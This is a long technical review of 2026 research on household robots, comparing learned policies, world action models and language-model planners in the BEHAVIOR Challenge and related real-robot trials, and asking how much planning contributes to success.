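The 2026 network scored 0.392 over all 100 chores. On the 50 chores from the previous year it scored 0.371, up from 0.260, although each attempt had a quarter less time. It handled all 100 chores alone, whereas the 2025 entry used four networks for 50. Larchenko and colleagues had concluded that the old system needed more training, so they trained the new one for much longer. They also fixed bugs and changed how the network controls the torso, so they can't tell how much each change contributed.

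They also rebuilt the stages. When they compared the old, equal-length stages with people's notes on the recordings, only about half the frames in a typical stage belonged to the same step of the chore. The borders between stages were no closer to the real borders between steps than random ones. The new system has 413 stages based on the notes, between 2 and 9 per chore. A script lines up the demonstrations of a chore and places the borders where the demonstrators agree. Where they worked in different orders, for instance when sorting a pile of things, the whole stretch becomes one stage with no fixed order.

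The system's vote covers the last 120 simulator steps, or four seconds. The system stays in each stage for at least two-thirds of the shortest time any demonstrator spent on it. The network predicts one second of movement at a time. The robot executes most of each prediction at double speed, so it needs a new one in less than half a second. At that rate, the network makes roughly 800 predictions in the time a person needs for an average chore.

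The label for each new chore began as a mixture of labels for old chores. The label for freezing fruit, for example, started as a mixture of those for freezing pies, clearing food into the fridge and storing food. People and language models chose which labels to mix, and the network then trained on 200 demonstrations of the new chore as usual. The mixtures show that chores overlap a great deal, but not that the robot could do a chore without demonstrations of it.

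The network recovered from mistakes more often than its predecessor, although its training data still contained no recordings of recoveries. In one attempt, it dropped a beetroot, picked it up and carried on. In another, it put a rubbish bin down too early and then dropped the can straight in, whereas the demonstrators would have picked the bin up again at that point. These recoveries do not show that the network replanned. Having been trained on many examples of cans going into different bins, it could have produced the right movement from the current scene alone, much as Herbert's arm pulled back whenever its hand closed on something.

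This flexibility had narrow limits. The score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero. In seven of the ten test kitchens, the bacon was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 centimetres below its position in all 199 training demonstrations. The other three attempts also scored zero, so the shelf can't be the only reason. A list of steps would not have helped a robot that couldn't handle the lower shelf, because the step was still "take the bacon out of the fridge".

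Larchenko and colleagues also tried the corrective data that Ross and Bagnell's analysis recommends. They reloaded the simulator at the moment of a failure and had a person steer the robot until it recovered. This raised the Q-score for setting up a coffee station from 0.267 to 0.367, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Scripted recoveries raised success at turning on a radio from about 50 percent to between 60 and 75 percent. Collecting such data for 100 chores took too much work. In its final entry, the team used GPT-6 Astra to control the robot for 14 chores on which the network was weak.

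### The runner-up and its progress estimator

*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also had no language-model agent but scored much higher. It took second place, with a Q-score of 0.615 and 41.2 percent full-task success on the private test. On the public arrangements of the 50 older chores, it finished 38.1 percent, about three times the rate of the 2025 winner, again with less time. In a comparison on 60 chores, its quickest version took about three and a half minutes on average when it finished, while the people steering the robot had taken more than five.

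The system is a world action model, a network that generates a short video of what the cameras will show next, along with the matching movements. He and his colleagues started with π0.5 and saw a substantial improvement when they switched to Cosmos 3, an NVIDIA model trained on large amounts of video.

A separate progress estimator gives the network an estimate of how far the chore has got. One part of the estimator uses images from the last two seconds to assign the current moment to one of 5 to 15 stages of equal length. The estimator keeps its last three predictions and moves forward one stage if at least two of them are for the next stage, or if all three are for the one after that. It moves back only if all three are for the previous stage, and it never leaves the final stage.

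The other part uses recent images and joint readings to recognise the robot's current subtask, such as opening a door or driving across the room. The system then switches to one of four sets of weights, specialised for picking up, placing, opening or closing. This resembles a planner selecting skills, except that this part recognises what the robot is already doing instead of deciding what to do next.

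He and colleagues tested the stage tracker against a clock that used no camera input and divided the time limit into equal parts. The Q-score was 0.480 with the clock and 0.494 with the tracker, and full-task success was 25.2 percent with the clock and 26.9 percent with the tracker. Both versions gave the network a stage, so the test doesn't measure how it would perform without one. But accurate tracking seems to have contributed little to the final score.

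Specialisation contributed more. Seventeen of the chores begin in the same kitchen, with nearly the same view, and the network could confuse them. The team therefore sorted the 100 chores into 17 groups so that no two chores in a group start in the same room, and trained separate weights for each group. This raised the Q-score from 0.434 to 0.494. Choosing the best settings for each chore and adding the four skill sets raised it to 0.581.

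The results for each chore, based on 30 attempts on the public arrangements, fit poorly with the idea that robots fail because chores are long.

| Chore | Q-score | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up trash | 1.00 | 30 of 30 |
| Making microwave popcorn | 0.97 | 29 of 30 |
| Moving boxes to storage | 0.93 | 28 of 30 |
| Cooking hot dogs | 0.90 | 26 of 30 |
| Sorting vegetables | 0.71 | 1 of 30 |
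| Turning on a radio | 0.67 | 20 of 30 |
| Picking up toys | 0.45 | 0 of 30 |
| Vacuuming floors | 0.10 | 3 of 30 |
| Attaching a camera to a tripod | 0.07 | 2 of 30 |

The robot nearly always succeeded at making popcorn, which takes several steps in a fixed order. It failed a third of the time at turning on a radio, which has a single goal condition. Attaching a camera to a tripod requires precision but hardly any foresight. The floor-cleaning result is odd because robot vacuums do this job in people's homes every day, with simpler bodies built for it. When sorting vegetables, the robot met 71 percent of the goal conditions but finished the chore in only one of 30 attempts, which shows that partial credit can be misleading.

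He and colleagues also calculated the share of test arrangements that any version of their system had ever finished, which was 79.5 percent. This figure includes lucky attempts, so nobody should expect a single robot to match it. But luck can't complete a chore that requires an ability the robot lacks, so about four in five of these arrangements did not strictly require a planner, and the main problem with them was reliability. The remaining fifth could include chores that need planning, as well as grasps that were too hard.

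### Why predicting video is not the same as planning

A world action model predicts the future, but it differs from a planner in how far ahead it predicts and how it uses the prediction.

The network from He et al. predicts 32 movement steps at 15 steps a second, together with matching video. That covers 2.1 seconds, or 0.6 percent of an average demonstration. The video may show the plate coming to rest in the rack, but it ends about three minutes before a badly placed plate would prevent the door from closing.

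The network generates five versions of the next movement but doesn't compare their predicted outcomes. In the usual setting, the system averages the versions and takes a majority vote on whether each gripper should open. Another setting picks the version most similar to the others. A planner would predict the outcome of each version, score the outcomes by how much closer they bring the chore to completion, and choose the version with the best score. Developers could build a planner on a world action model by adding such a score and a search. Cosmos Policy, a related model, predicts expected reward as well as future images, and has a version that plans.

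Video prediction may help mainly during training. He and colleagues cite experiments with another world action model, Fast-WAM, on shorter manipulation tasks. Leaving video prediction out of training hurt performance more than leaving it out while the robot worked. Learning to predict how a towel will move when someone lifts a corner probably teaches a network how towels behave, and the robot can use this without predicting video each time.

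The robot also scored higher when it looked more often instead of committing to a longer stretch of movement. Its Q-score was 0.575 when it carried out about two-thirds of a second of movement between predictions, and 0.549 when it carried out twice as much. A system that relied on long forecasts would need to look less often.

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, presents a related design, A2-WLA. Its network predicts features of the future scene instead of full images, and generates 50 movement steps, of which the robot carries out at most 32. One shared network scored 0.452 on 50 chores, and versions specialised for particular chores scored 0.576. Without a reasoning agent, the specialised versions scored 0.604 over all 100 chores on the public arrangements, with a full-task success rate of 40.6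 percent.

An entry named A2-WLA scored only 0.495 and 30.9 percent on the private test, according to the official ranking. That entry may have been an earlier version, but picking the best specialised network for each chore by its public score also tends to inflate that score, so the private results are better evidence. The system by He and colleagues scored almost the same on both tests.

### Did the 2026 winner plan?

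The 2026 winner, The North Star from Huawei's Noah's Ark laboratory, did have a planner, though most of the planning took place before the test. The team scored 0.683 with 48.2 percent full-task success, according to 网易's *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026). A year earlier it came fourth with 0.120.

For the new system, a language model wrote and ran code on training versions of the chores. It read the task descriptions and example demonstrations, tried out actions, and wrote programs that connected the robot's perception to its movements. Each program set the order of the steps, checked whether each step had worked and specified what to do if it hadn't. The model then used logs and videos of the result to find the faulty part and rewrite it. People could also make corrections.

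A finished program runs on its own checks and branches. During the test, the system chose between a stored program and a VLA using notes on where each program works well. The programs therefore resemble the behaviour tree that a planner had generated in advance. A language model worked out the steps before the test, much as human demonstrators did for the runner-up.

| System | Where the order of steps came from | Test | Q-score | Full-task success |
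|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, 2025 | Demonstrations | 50 chores, private | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| Larchenko and colleagues, network alone | Demonstrations | 100 chores, public | 0.392 | – |
| A2-WLA, without the reasoning agent | Demonstrations | 100 chores, public | 0.604 | 40.6% |
| He and colleagues | Demonstrations | 100 chores, private | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| The North Star | Programs written beforehand, and demonstrations | 100 chores, private | 0.683 | 48.2% |

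With 2,000 attempts per team, chance would move each success rate by only about one percentage point, so it doesn't explain the winner's seven-point lead. But the lead doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the programs also used geometric tools and explicit checks on whether a grasp had succeeded. These address the dexterity problems that dominated the failure counts. Another world action model came third, with 39.6 percent.

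### What the demonstrators had already done

These robots use no planner while they work, but they learned the order of the steps from the 200 demonstrations of each chore. A high score shows that a network can carry out a familiar sequence in a new arrangement. The contest doesn't test whether it could work out a sequence for a chore that nobody had demonstrated.

Needing demonstrations of each chore may not limit the usefulness of these systems much for many households. Most homes need the same few dozen chores week after week, and a manufacturer could record the demonstrations for each one once and sell the result to everybody. Each new chore requires 20 hours of demonstrations. The improvements that raised the scores most also tied the systems more closely to the chores they were trained on, by using separate weights for groups of chores and choosing settings for each chore.

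Engineers also supplied some of the judgement by writing rules. The rule for reopening a gripper now depends on the chore, the stage and the hand. In Larchenko and colleagues' version, a gripper may stay fully closed only where more than 15 percent of the demonstrators closed theirs for at least half a second, for instance to press a button. The 2025 winner also had a rule that returned the radio chore to an earlier stage. Such rules do a small part of what a planner would do, which is to specify what should happen after a particular mistake. They could be written because somebody had watched the robot make that mistake many times.

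A simulated home is also more forgiving than a real one in some respects. Nobody walks through the kitchen or moves the bowl, and each attempt starts from a fresh arrangement, so mistakes don't carry over from one attempt to the next. Even so, the best system without a planner left nearly six in ten chores unfinished. Only the chores in the top few rows of the table come close to being finished often enough for a resident to leave the robot alone.

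### Results on real robots

On a real robot, the A2-WLA network succeeded in 57.9 percent of 240 trials, compared with 26.7 percent for π0.5. The trials covered 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, such as storing things, preparing food and using tools. Most of these tasks were much shorter than the contest's chores.

A longer test, making pour-over coffee, took about four minutes. When the robot failed at either of two steps involving the paper filter, retrying with the same network succeeded in only 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. After the team added a small network that adjusts the movement according to what the robot has just done, retries succeeded in 94 and 82 of 100 trials, respectively. The robot needed a different movement at the same step, not a different plan for making coffee.

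A household contest in Beijing in August 2026 sent robots through a living room, bedroom, bathroom and balcony on a course that took about 30 minutes. At a random point a parcel arrived at the door, and the robot had to fetch it and then resume its work. 北青网's *全自主参赛拿下三项金牌* (2026) reports that a robot from the Chinese company Galbot picked up clutter, put a wallet in its proper place, and washed, hung up and folded clothes. The robot had no operator and beat 15 other teams. Most teams chose teleoperation, even though the rules halved their scores for it.

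The article is close to an advertisement, and a single winning run is weak evidence of reliability. Returning to an interrupted chore mainly requires a record of where the robot stopped, which stage tracking can provide. Leaving the laundry to answer the door requires deciding which task comes first, though a fixed rule could be enough for that. Galbot says one world action model produces both the decisions and the movements, so its system may do more planning than the BEHAVIOR runner-up.

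The closest result in unseen homes without a separate planner is still π0.5's test in three real houses, where the chores were familiar and the scoring gave partial credit. Huh and colleagues' humanoid gathered coffee bags and threw out spoiled milk in a kitchen from which it had no training data, but GPT Astra chose the steps.

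## What changes when a planner is added

When GPT Astra directed Huh and colleagues' humanoid around a kitchen, it ordered the steps, picked out objects in the camera images, and revised its next decision when a movement failed. A general-purpose model added to a robot usually does several such jobs at once, and only ordering the steps is long-horizon planning. Measuring where a carton stands or detecting that it has slipped out of the gripper doesn't require considering the rest of the chore. If a robot scores higher with such a model, the improvement may therefore come from better measurements or second attempts rather than from planning. The most useful experiments switch these jobs on and off separately.

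### Correcting a failed movement

A2-MEAS, the full system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, adds a reasoning layer to the A2-WLA network. A vision-language model with 27 billion parameters tracks the chore's goal and reviews the recent images and movements when something goes wrong. It can call other programs to find an object, follow it or check whether the gripper is holding it. It then writes an instruction, such as to lift a tilted coffee filter, line it up with the cup and lower it again. An added network, called an adapter, turns this instruction into changes to the next movement. The robot has at most three retries and 60 seconds for each problem.

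The reasoning layer raised the Q-score from 0.604 to 0.641 on the public arrangements of all 100 BEHAVIOR chores. Full-task success rose from 40.6 to 45.4 percent, or 48 more finished chores in 1,000 attempts. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large, but the team selected these records from its evaluation batches, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

The gain almost disappeared on the private test. The full system finished 641 of 2,000 attempts and the network alone finished 619, a difference well within what chance could produce. A memory limit had forced the team to replace the 27-billion-parameter model with one of 2 billion, which was worse at detecting when to intervene and sometimes interrupted the robot for no reason.

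The team also compared ways of correcting the robot on 12 chores, with ten attempts at each. Without correction, the Q-score was 0.531. Restating the instruction after a failure raised it to 0.567, calculating a corrected hand position raised it to 0.608, and the adapter raised it to 0.611. More than half of the adapter's benefit thus came from changing how the robot moved, which a better list of steps would not have done. Nearly all of that benefit also depended on memory, since the score fell to 0.536 when the adapter received only the latest record of what the robot had done.

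A very small network can do some of this correction. The adapter that fixed most of the failed retries in the coffee-making trials had only about 860,000 parameters, which is enough to adjust a grasp but not to plan household tasks.

### Choosing the next step in a familiar chore

The same team tested step selection more directly. One network received only the instruction for the whole chore, while another also received a "current focus", the step a vision-language model had selected for the robot. Both had trained on demonstrations of the same 12 chores. The network without the focus finished 55 of 120 attempts, and the one with it finished 37. The biggest drop was in bringing water, from eight successes in ten to three.

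Because these were two different networks, the researchers then ran the second one with and without the focus. It finished 37 attempts with the focus and 36 without. Even with the simulator helping to judge when each step was complete and which step was possible next, the robot finished 30 attempts in a fixed order and 33 when it could change the order. Choosing the next step explicitly added almost nothing for chores that people had already demonstrated 200 times.

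Black and colleagues had reached a similar result with π0.5, which normally predicts its own subtask before it moves. The full model scored best, followed by a version that had learned from subtask labels during training but predicted no subtasks while it worked. A version trained without those labels did much worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from the labels people had added to the training recordings. When GPT-4 chose the subtasks from a list of common ones, the robot did worse than in any other version. π0.5 did at least as well choosing its own subtasks as it did when a human expert chose them.

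*Cortex* (2026) includes a comparison on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, in which every planner directed the same π0.5 policy.

| What chose the steps | Success |
|---|---|
| No separate planner | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0% |
| Cortex's own planner, trained for the job | 95.5% |

GPT-5.4 can certainly plan how to put two things in a basket, but *Cortex* attributes the losses to instructions that did not account for what the arm could physically do at that moment. A planner can also change the instruction too early or word it in a way that was absent from the policy's training data. The Cortex planner avoided some of these problems by choosing from 32 standard skills and keeping a written record of completed steps. With it, the success rate was three percentage points higher than with π0.5 alone, on tasks where π0.5 already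 succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### GPT-6 Astra at the controls

Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra control the simulated robot for whole chores, without their learned policy. Astra's average Q-score on 14 chores was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy. When installing smoke detectors, Astra scored 1.0 and the policy scored 0.10.

The choice of chores favoured Astra. It practised 27 chores, and the team then assigned it 14 on which the policy was weak, either because Astra had done better in the team's trials or because the policy scored about zero. The team's score over all 100 chores rose much less than on these 14, from 0.392 to 0.446, with 106 of the 140 planned Astra attempts complete by the deadline. If the other 34 had gone as well, the total would have been about 0.47.

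Astra practiced each chore in separate training arrangements. It saved the scene just before a difficult part, tried the part, and received a report of which goal conditions it had met. It could then restore the scene and try again. If it kept failing, it stepped through recordings of people doing the same part and compared their movements with its own. When a part worked, Astra wrote down the exact commands and measurements, and later rehearsed the whole chore from the start. No network weights changed. Each test attempt began with a copy of the practice conversation and notes, but Astra could not restore the scene or receive goal reports during the test.

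In a home, the scene can't be restored after a plate breaks, though a manufacturer could run this practice in simulation before selling the robot. It is less clear how well the lessons transfer. When the team moved the practice sessions to new arrangements, 8 of 17 first attempts succeeded with the notes alone.

A typical test attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than real time. It cost tens of dollars, compared with about 30 cents per attempt in a full evaluation of the learned policy. The simulator also paused while Astra was processing, whereas a pan of milk on a real hob would keep heating and boil over.

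It is hard to tell how much of Astra's lead came from planning. Astra began practice by listing the hard parts of each chore, such as grasps, presses, insertions, doors and hand-overs, and spent most of the session getting those movements right. The human demonstrations showed the order of the steps. Astra also had better measurements than the policy, which worked from colour images without depth. One of Astra's tools used depth images to give the position of every visible point, with a worst error of about a thousandth of a millimetre, which is far more precise than real depth cameras.

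An earlier version of the tools estimated positions from the flat images and missed grasps by centimetres. Another sent short bursts of movement, which left Astra unable to tell what had happened. The new version pursued one goal at a time, such as a hand position, and reported whether the robot had reached it or got stuck. Larchenko and colleagues thought these changes mattered more than the wording of the prompts. Astra's remaining failures support this view. It struggled with pouring and precise placement, and sometimes knocked things over. It could also fail to check a chore properly and get stuck in a loop when the chore looked finished but wasn't.

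Planning may still be part of the explanation. Astra had to combine its notes with a new arrangement of objects and decide what to do when a movement stalled. But the team didn't test Astra with a fixed list of steps or give the learned policy the same measurements, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed to the difference between 0.639 and 0.108.

### A monitor that calls for help

The same team had earlier tried a cheaper arrangement in which the learned policy normally stayed in control. A second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, monitored the three cameras at one image per second and recorded progress. If the robot repeatedly missed a grasp or fell over, Sol described a way to recover and Astra took control for at most 900 movement steps, or 30 seconds. Astra could take over up to three times per attempt.

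The team could not attribute any gain to the interventions. On one chore, two monitored runs scored 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the policy alone, but Astra never acted in one of those runs. The team then gave Sol a file of known failures for each chore. All eight attempts at attaching a camera to a tripod and making cabinet doors still scored zero.

Astra could handle short rescues. In separate experiments, the researchers turned policy failures into exercises of 15 to 30 seconds, such as grasping or releasing one object, and Astra solved every exercise they tried. In the monitored system, however, control went back to the learned policy after each rescue. If the policy couldn't fit the camera onto the tripod, it failed at the same point again, because the rescue only repaired the situation and couldn't supply the missing skill.

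### All 100 chores with a general model

SenseNova, another group, used GPT-6 Astra on all the chores instead of a selected few. Its system prepared packages of knowledge from the demonstrations and kept them fixed during testing. He and colleagues report that it finished 37 percent of the chores within the official step limit, with one attempt at each. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 28 to 47 percent. That range includes the 41.2 percent that He and colleagues achieved without a language-model agent, so these results don't show that either approach is better.

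The systems differ greatly in how many tokens and how much time they use. SenseNova's preparation and testing together used an average of more than 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per chore. A token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes.

He and colleagues also describe two smaller experiments, both with systems called RoboHarness. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 coordinate π0.5 and a conventional planning program, and the system finished 43.3 percent of attempts on six selected chores. Qu and colleagues gave a Qwen model tools for marking and tracking points in an image. It reached a Q-score of 0.445 on ten chores, which is respectable for a model with no robot training, but people had written separate prompts for each chore, and those prompts included part of the planning.

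### Known skills in a new order

Chores that a robot has been shown in training are a poor test of planning because the network has already learned the order of the steps. Wen, Wang and colleagues (*Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve*, 2026) trained a π0.5 policy only on single steps and short recordings, such as covering a block or pressing a button. They then gave it one instruction with 6 to 18 steps in an order they chose.

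Tested on one step at a time, the policy succeeded in 85 percent of trials. If it had kept up that rate independently at each step, the expected number of steps completed before the first failure would be

p + p² + … + pᴸ = p(1 − pᴸ)/(1 − p)

where p = 0.85 and L is the number of steps in the instruction. Averaged over the five lengths in the test, this comes to about 4.7. The policy actually completed only 0.93 steps on average. Most of the shortfall must therefore have come from somewhere other than its ability to do single steps.

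One instruction, to uncover the block and then cover it again, shows the difficulty. When the block is uncovered, the scene is both the end of the first step and the start of the second. A policy given the whole instruction has to infer from the images which step applies.

Wen and colleagues added a system that splits the instruction into steps once, at the start. During the task, it records which steps are complete, locates the objects for the current step and uses a separate network to estimate progress. With the same policy, the average rose from 0.93 steps to 3.60. It reached 7.35 when the researchers also trained the policy to use marked object positions and recent images. Memory also improved the progress estimate. The network moved on to the next step at the right time in 77.0 percent of cases with one image and 96.6 percent with six.

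This large gain came from stage tracking. It is little evidence about planning, because the instruction specified the order of the steps. A resident also specifies the order when they tell a robot to empty the bin, then wipe the table, then fetch the post.

The chemistry and washing tests in *Cortex* come closer to showing what happens when a plan is missing. Each test had 14 steps on a real two-armed robot, and *Cortex* describes the procedures as new to the planner. The skill policy had been trained on about ten hours of short segments.

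| Who or what chose the steps | Chemistry, finished of 20 | Washing, finished of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with the whole instruction | 0 | 0 |
| A policy with short memory and the whole instruction | 0 | 0 |
| Cortex | 13 | 11 |
| A person | 15 | 14 |

A person directing the same skills failed 5 times in one set of 20 attempts and 6 times in another, so those failures probably had more to do with the movements than with the plan. A 75 percent success rate on a 14-step procedure corresponds to about 98 percent per step. Cortex, the software planner, finished two or three fewer attempts than the person, which could easily be chance. A planner was clearly useful here, but the system accepts anything from a bare goal to a complete list of steps, so the scores don't show how much of the order the planner had to work out.

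General models can also make surprising mistakes when they have to order the steps themselves. In Li and colleagues' simulated homes, a planner given a structured description of the scene still produced a correct sequence at most 35 percent of the time. It failed to track details such as which gripper was already full.

Another remedy is to keep the plan short-lived. *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that rewrites its list of remaining steps from the current image each time it runs. It also draws a path on the image for the robot's hand to follow. If the robot misses a cup, picking up the cup stays on the list. The training data included invented mistakes, such as a robot holding sushi when it should have taken corn, so that the model would learn to add "drop the sushi". A list like this can cover a long chore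 without relying on predictions made minutes earlier.

### Finding the way around a home

*Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) adds route planning to the policy that came second in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge. A language model divides each chore into driving and object-handling steps. An ordinary route-finding program does most of the driving, and the policy takes over once the robot is close to its target. If the target is out of sight, the robot drives towards unexplored parts of the home until its object detector finds it.

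Over 50 chores, the average Q-score rose by 113 percent, from about 0.08 to 0.17. The starting score was unusually low, since the same policy had scored 0.251 in the official contest. Choe and colleagues reran the policy in their own set-up because they considered the published settings hard to compare. Their system improved on 31 chores, matched the policy on 16 and did worse on three. It failed completely at loading the car, a chore on which the policy alone had scored 0.30. They attribute the losses to the route planner taking over in situations the policy handled better, such as carrying things through a narrow doorway.

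An experiment on 12 of the chores separates the effect of the list of steps from that of the route planner. The policy alone averaged 0.14. Adding the list and a check on whether each step was complete, with the policy still driving, raised the average to 0.20. Adding the route planner raised it to 0.29. The list and completion check account for about two-fifths of the total gain, and route planning for the rest.

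The completion check was crucial. Normally the system waits for a gripper or arm movement that suggests a step is done, then queries a vision-language model to confirm it. When the researchers had it query the model every ten seconds instead, the average fell from 0.29 to 0.16, almost to its starting level. In one case, the model reported that the robot had picked up a trash can because the can was visible in the head camera's image, although the gripper had never closed. The robot then moved on to the next step without the can.

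Some of the gain came from putting steps in the right order. To store Halloween decorations, the robot has to open a cabinet and put two candles inside. The policy alone picked up both candles first and had no free hand for the door, whereas the system with a planner opened the cabinet first. This is a planning problem, though a fixed rule to open containers before filling them would also solve it.

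The route planner looks ahead in the same way as a mapping vacuum, and it needs a map with labelled rooms. But it compares routes only by distance and collisions. It can plan a trip across the hall without the reason for the trip, and it doesn't plan what the robot does after arriving.

### Finishing one skill can leave the robot unready for the next

In Sutton and colleagues' terms, a list of steps works only if each skill ends in the start set of the next, meaning the states from which it can begin. Rui and colleagues tested this by having an agent combine π0.5 skills on BEHAVIOR chores and found, according to He and colleagues, that completing one skill doesn't necessarily leave the robot able to carry out the next. For example, a robot may hold a bottle firmly enough to carry it but at an angle that makes pouring impossible. A planner that works only with the names of steps would mark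 "pick up the bottle" as done and go on to the next step.

This may help explain why explicit step selection did so little for A2-WLA. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports the order of steps in 200 recordings of people packing a toolbox. In 161 of them, the person opened the lid before collecting tools. In the other 39, the person picked up a tool and put it down again before opening the lid. Thirty recordings included putting a drill in the box, but these had 16 different combinations of preceding steps, and no combination appeared more than five times. So a network may have learned how to place a drill but have hardly any experience of doing so after the steps it has just taken.

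To pick up a bottle in a way that suits pouring, a robot has to look ahead, but only by one step. People do this without thinking when they record demonstrations, so a policy trained on whole chores can copy the suitable grasp. When engineers build the chore from separately trained skills, something else has to account for the next step. The planner could specify a grasp that leaves the neck of the bottle free, or add a step in which the robot changes its grip.

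### A vague request in an unseen kitchen

The best case for a planner is a goal that nobody has broken into steps. HomeBody, which Huh and colleagues published in September 2026, used a Unitree G1 humanoid to handle two such requests in an unfamiliar kitchen. One was to clear up coffee bags and spoiled cartons, and the other was to fetch forgotten medicine.

The robot was first told to explore the kitchen. GPT Astra chose where it should stand, while the robot recorded video, depth images and laser scans. Astra then built a three-dimensional copy of the room from the recordings, which gave the system a map of places outside the camera's view. For each request, Astra called ready-made skills such as walking to a location, picking up an object, putting it down and opening a drawer. The skills had built-in retries and reported whether they had worked.

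The medicine request also required the robot to throw out a bad carton. Without being given the sequence of steps, the robot opened the drawer with its right hand, handed over the medicine, and then discarded the carton with its left hand.

This is open-ended planning, though the errand had only a handful of steps. Much of the difficulty also came from remembering where things were. If the resident had named the drawer, a fixed routine for fetching things from drawers might have been enough.

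Two successful requests in one kitchen can't establish how often HomeBody works. A proper trial would repeat each request many times in several kitchens, with the objects in different places, and count every failure and every time a person stepped in. It would also include requests from people outside the team, and cases where someone had moved the medicine since the robot explored. To isolate the value of Astra's planning, a person could choose the skills in some attempts, as in the Cortex experiments, and a fixed program could choose them in others. The trial would also need to time each attempt, because the project's video of the robot taking an object out of a drawer runs at up to 14 times normal speed.

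The value of a planner in these experiments depends mainly on how much of the order someone has already supplied.

| Type of request | Example | Where the order comes from | What adding a planner did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated chore | Bringing water | Recordings of people doing it | Choosing steps made almost no difference with the same network (37 finished attempts against 36), while correcting failed movements helped |
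| Known skills in a new order | "Uncover the block, then cover it again" | The person's instruction | Tracking steps and locating objects raised the average run from 0.93 to 3.60 steps in Wen and colleagues' test, without open-ended planning |
| Vague or new goal | "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" | The planner | It made the errand possible in Huh and colleagues' demonstration, with an unknown success rate |

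## Whether physical skill and planning ability arrive together in foundation models

When GPT-6 Astra controlled the simulated robot in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the same network chose the steps of each task and worked out where each hand should go. Astra is a foundation model, a large general-purpose network that also writes software and formats legal documents. If good physical skill is only available in models like this, a family that wants a robot to load the dishwasher will also get a capable planner, whether or not the chore requires one.

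People often mix up three claims about this:

- *Correlation*: models that plan better also tend to control robots better.
- *Necessity*: a robot can't have good physical skill unless the system that controls it can plan.
- *Transfer*: training a model for one of these abilities also gives it the other.

A correlation between physical skill and planning ability doesn't by itself show that one depends on the other. Schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older. If training for physical skill also improves planning, developers might produce a planner by accident, though they could still try to remove that ability. A skilled robot that can't plan would be impossible only if physical skill required planning.

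### Language models could plan before they could move anything

Language models could plan chores years before they could carry them out. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes SayCan, a Google system from April 2022. Its language model could split cleaning up a spill into steps, such as getting a rag and driving to the spill. Other software had to turn each step into movements, which proved harder. The roboticist Benjie Holson agrees in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*: "Ordering the steps is the easy part."

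In *Claude plays robotics*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues measured how far language models had since come. They gave twelve models control of a range of bodies, including a balancing pendulum, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and an arm that handles kitchen objects. Depending on the test, a model could set the movements directly, write a control program, train a small network by trial and error, or direct a pretrained controller. A composite score over most of these tests rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview.

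The models remained very poor at direct control. When they chose every movement of the arm themselves, the best model succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5 percent) at tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, and the worst in none. No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor, although the simulator paused while each model worked out its next action. Any of these models could presumably have listed the steps for moving a plate to a stove, so knowing the steps is not enough to carry them out.

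Berman and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before acting. This is more informative than comparing different models, because the network stays the same. Extra reasoning made no major difference to how well any Claude model handled objects. In navigation tests, where a ready-made controller did the walking, Mythos Preview scored 54.1 with the most reasoning and 40.2 with little. Reasoning thus seems to help models more with navigation than with handling objects.

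Better spatial information helped with the plate. The researchers let the models move a marker across the gripper camera's image to see which object was at that point and how far away it was. The added information raised Mythos Preview's success on ten arm tasks from 6 to 32 percent.

Even with a ready-made controller, the models didn't plan movement reliably. In one test they had to plan a complete walk from a map, without a camera they could use to correct mistakes on the way. A few practice runs were enough for an L-shaped hallway, but on a longer course neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded even after twenty.

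Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in practical jobs, had found similar weaknesses in 2025 with Butter-Bench, in which language models directed a robot vacuum through the parts of a butter delivery. The vacuum's own software handled the driving, so the test mostly measured judgement and planning. The best model scored 40 percent, while people averaged 95 percent. Models trained further for reasoning about the physical world did no better, which is some evidence that such training does not transfer to planning. All of these models predate Astra, so the scores are weak evidence about current planning ability.

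### A language model supervising a skill policy

The two abilities can also come from separate networks. Berman and colleagues paired each language model with MolmoAct, a VLA that proposed movements for the language model to accept, change or replace. Every language model did much better with MolmoAct than without it, but on the 40 standard tasks, every pair did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. Pairs with older language models lost most of MolmoAct's performance, while pairs with the best ones kept most of it. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode good movements too often.

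The researchers then tried three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. The strongest supervisors had some successes, and Mythos Preview did best, though each model had only 36 attempts.

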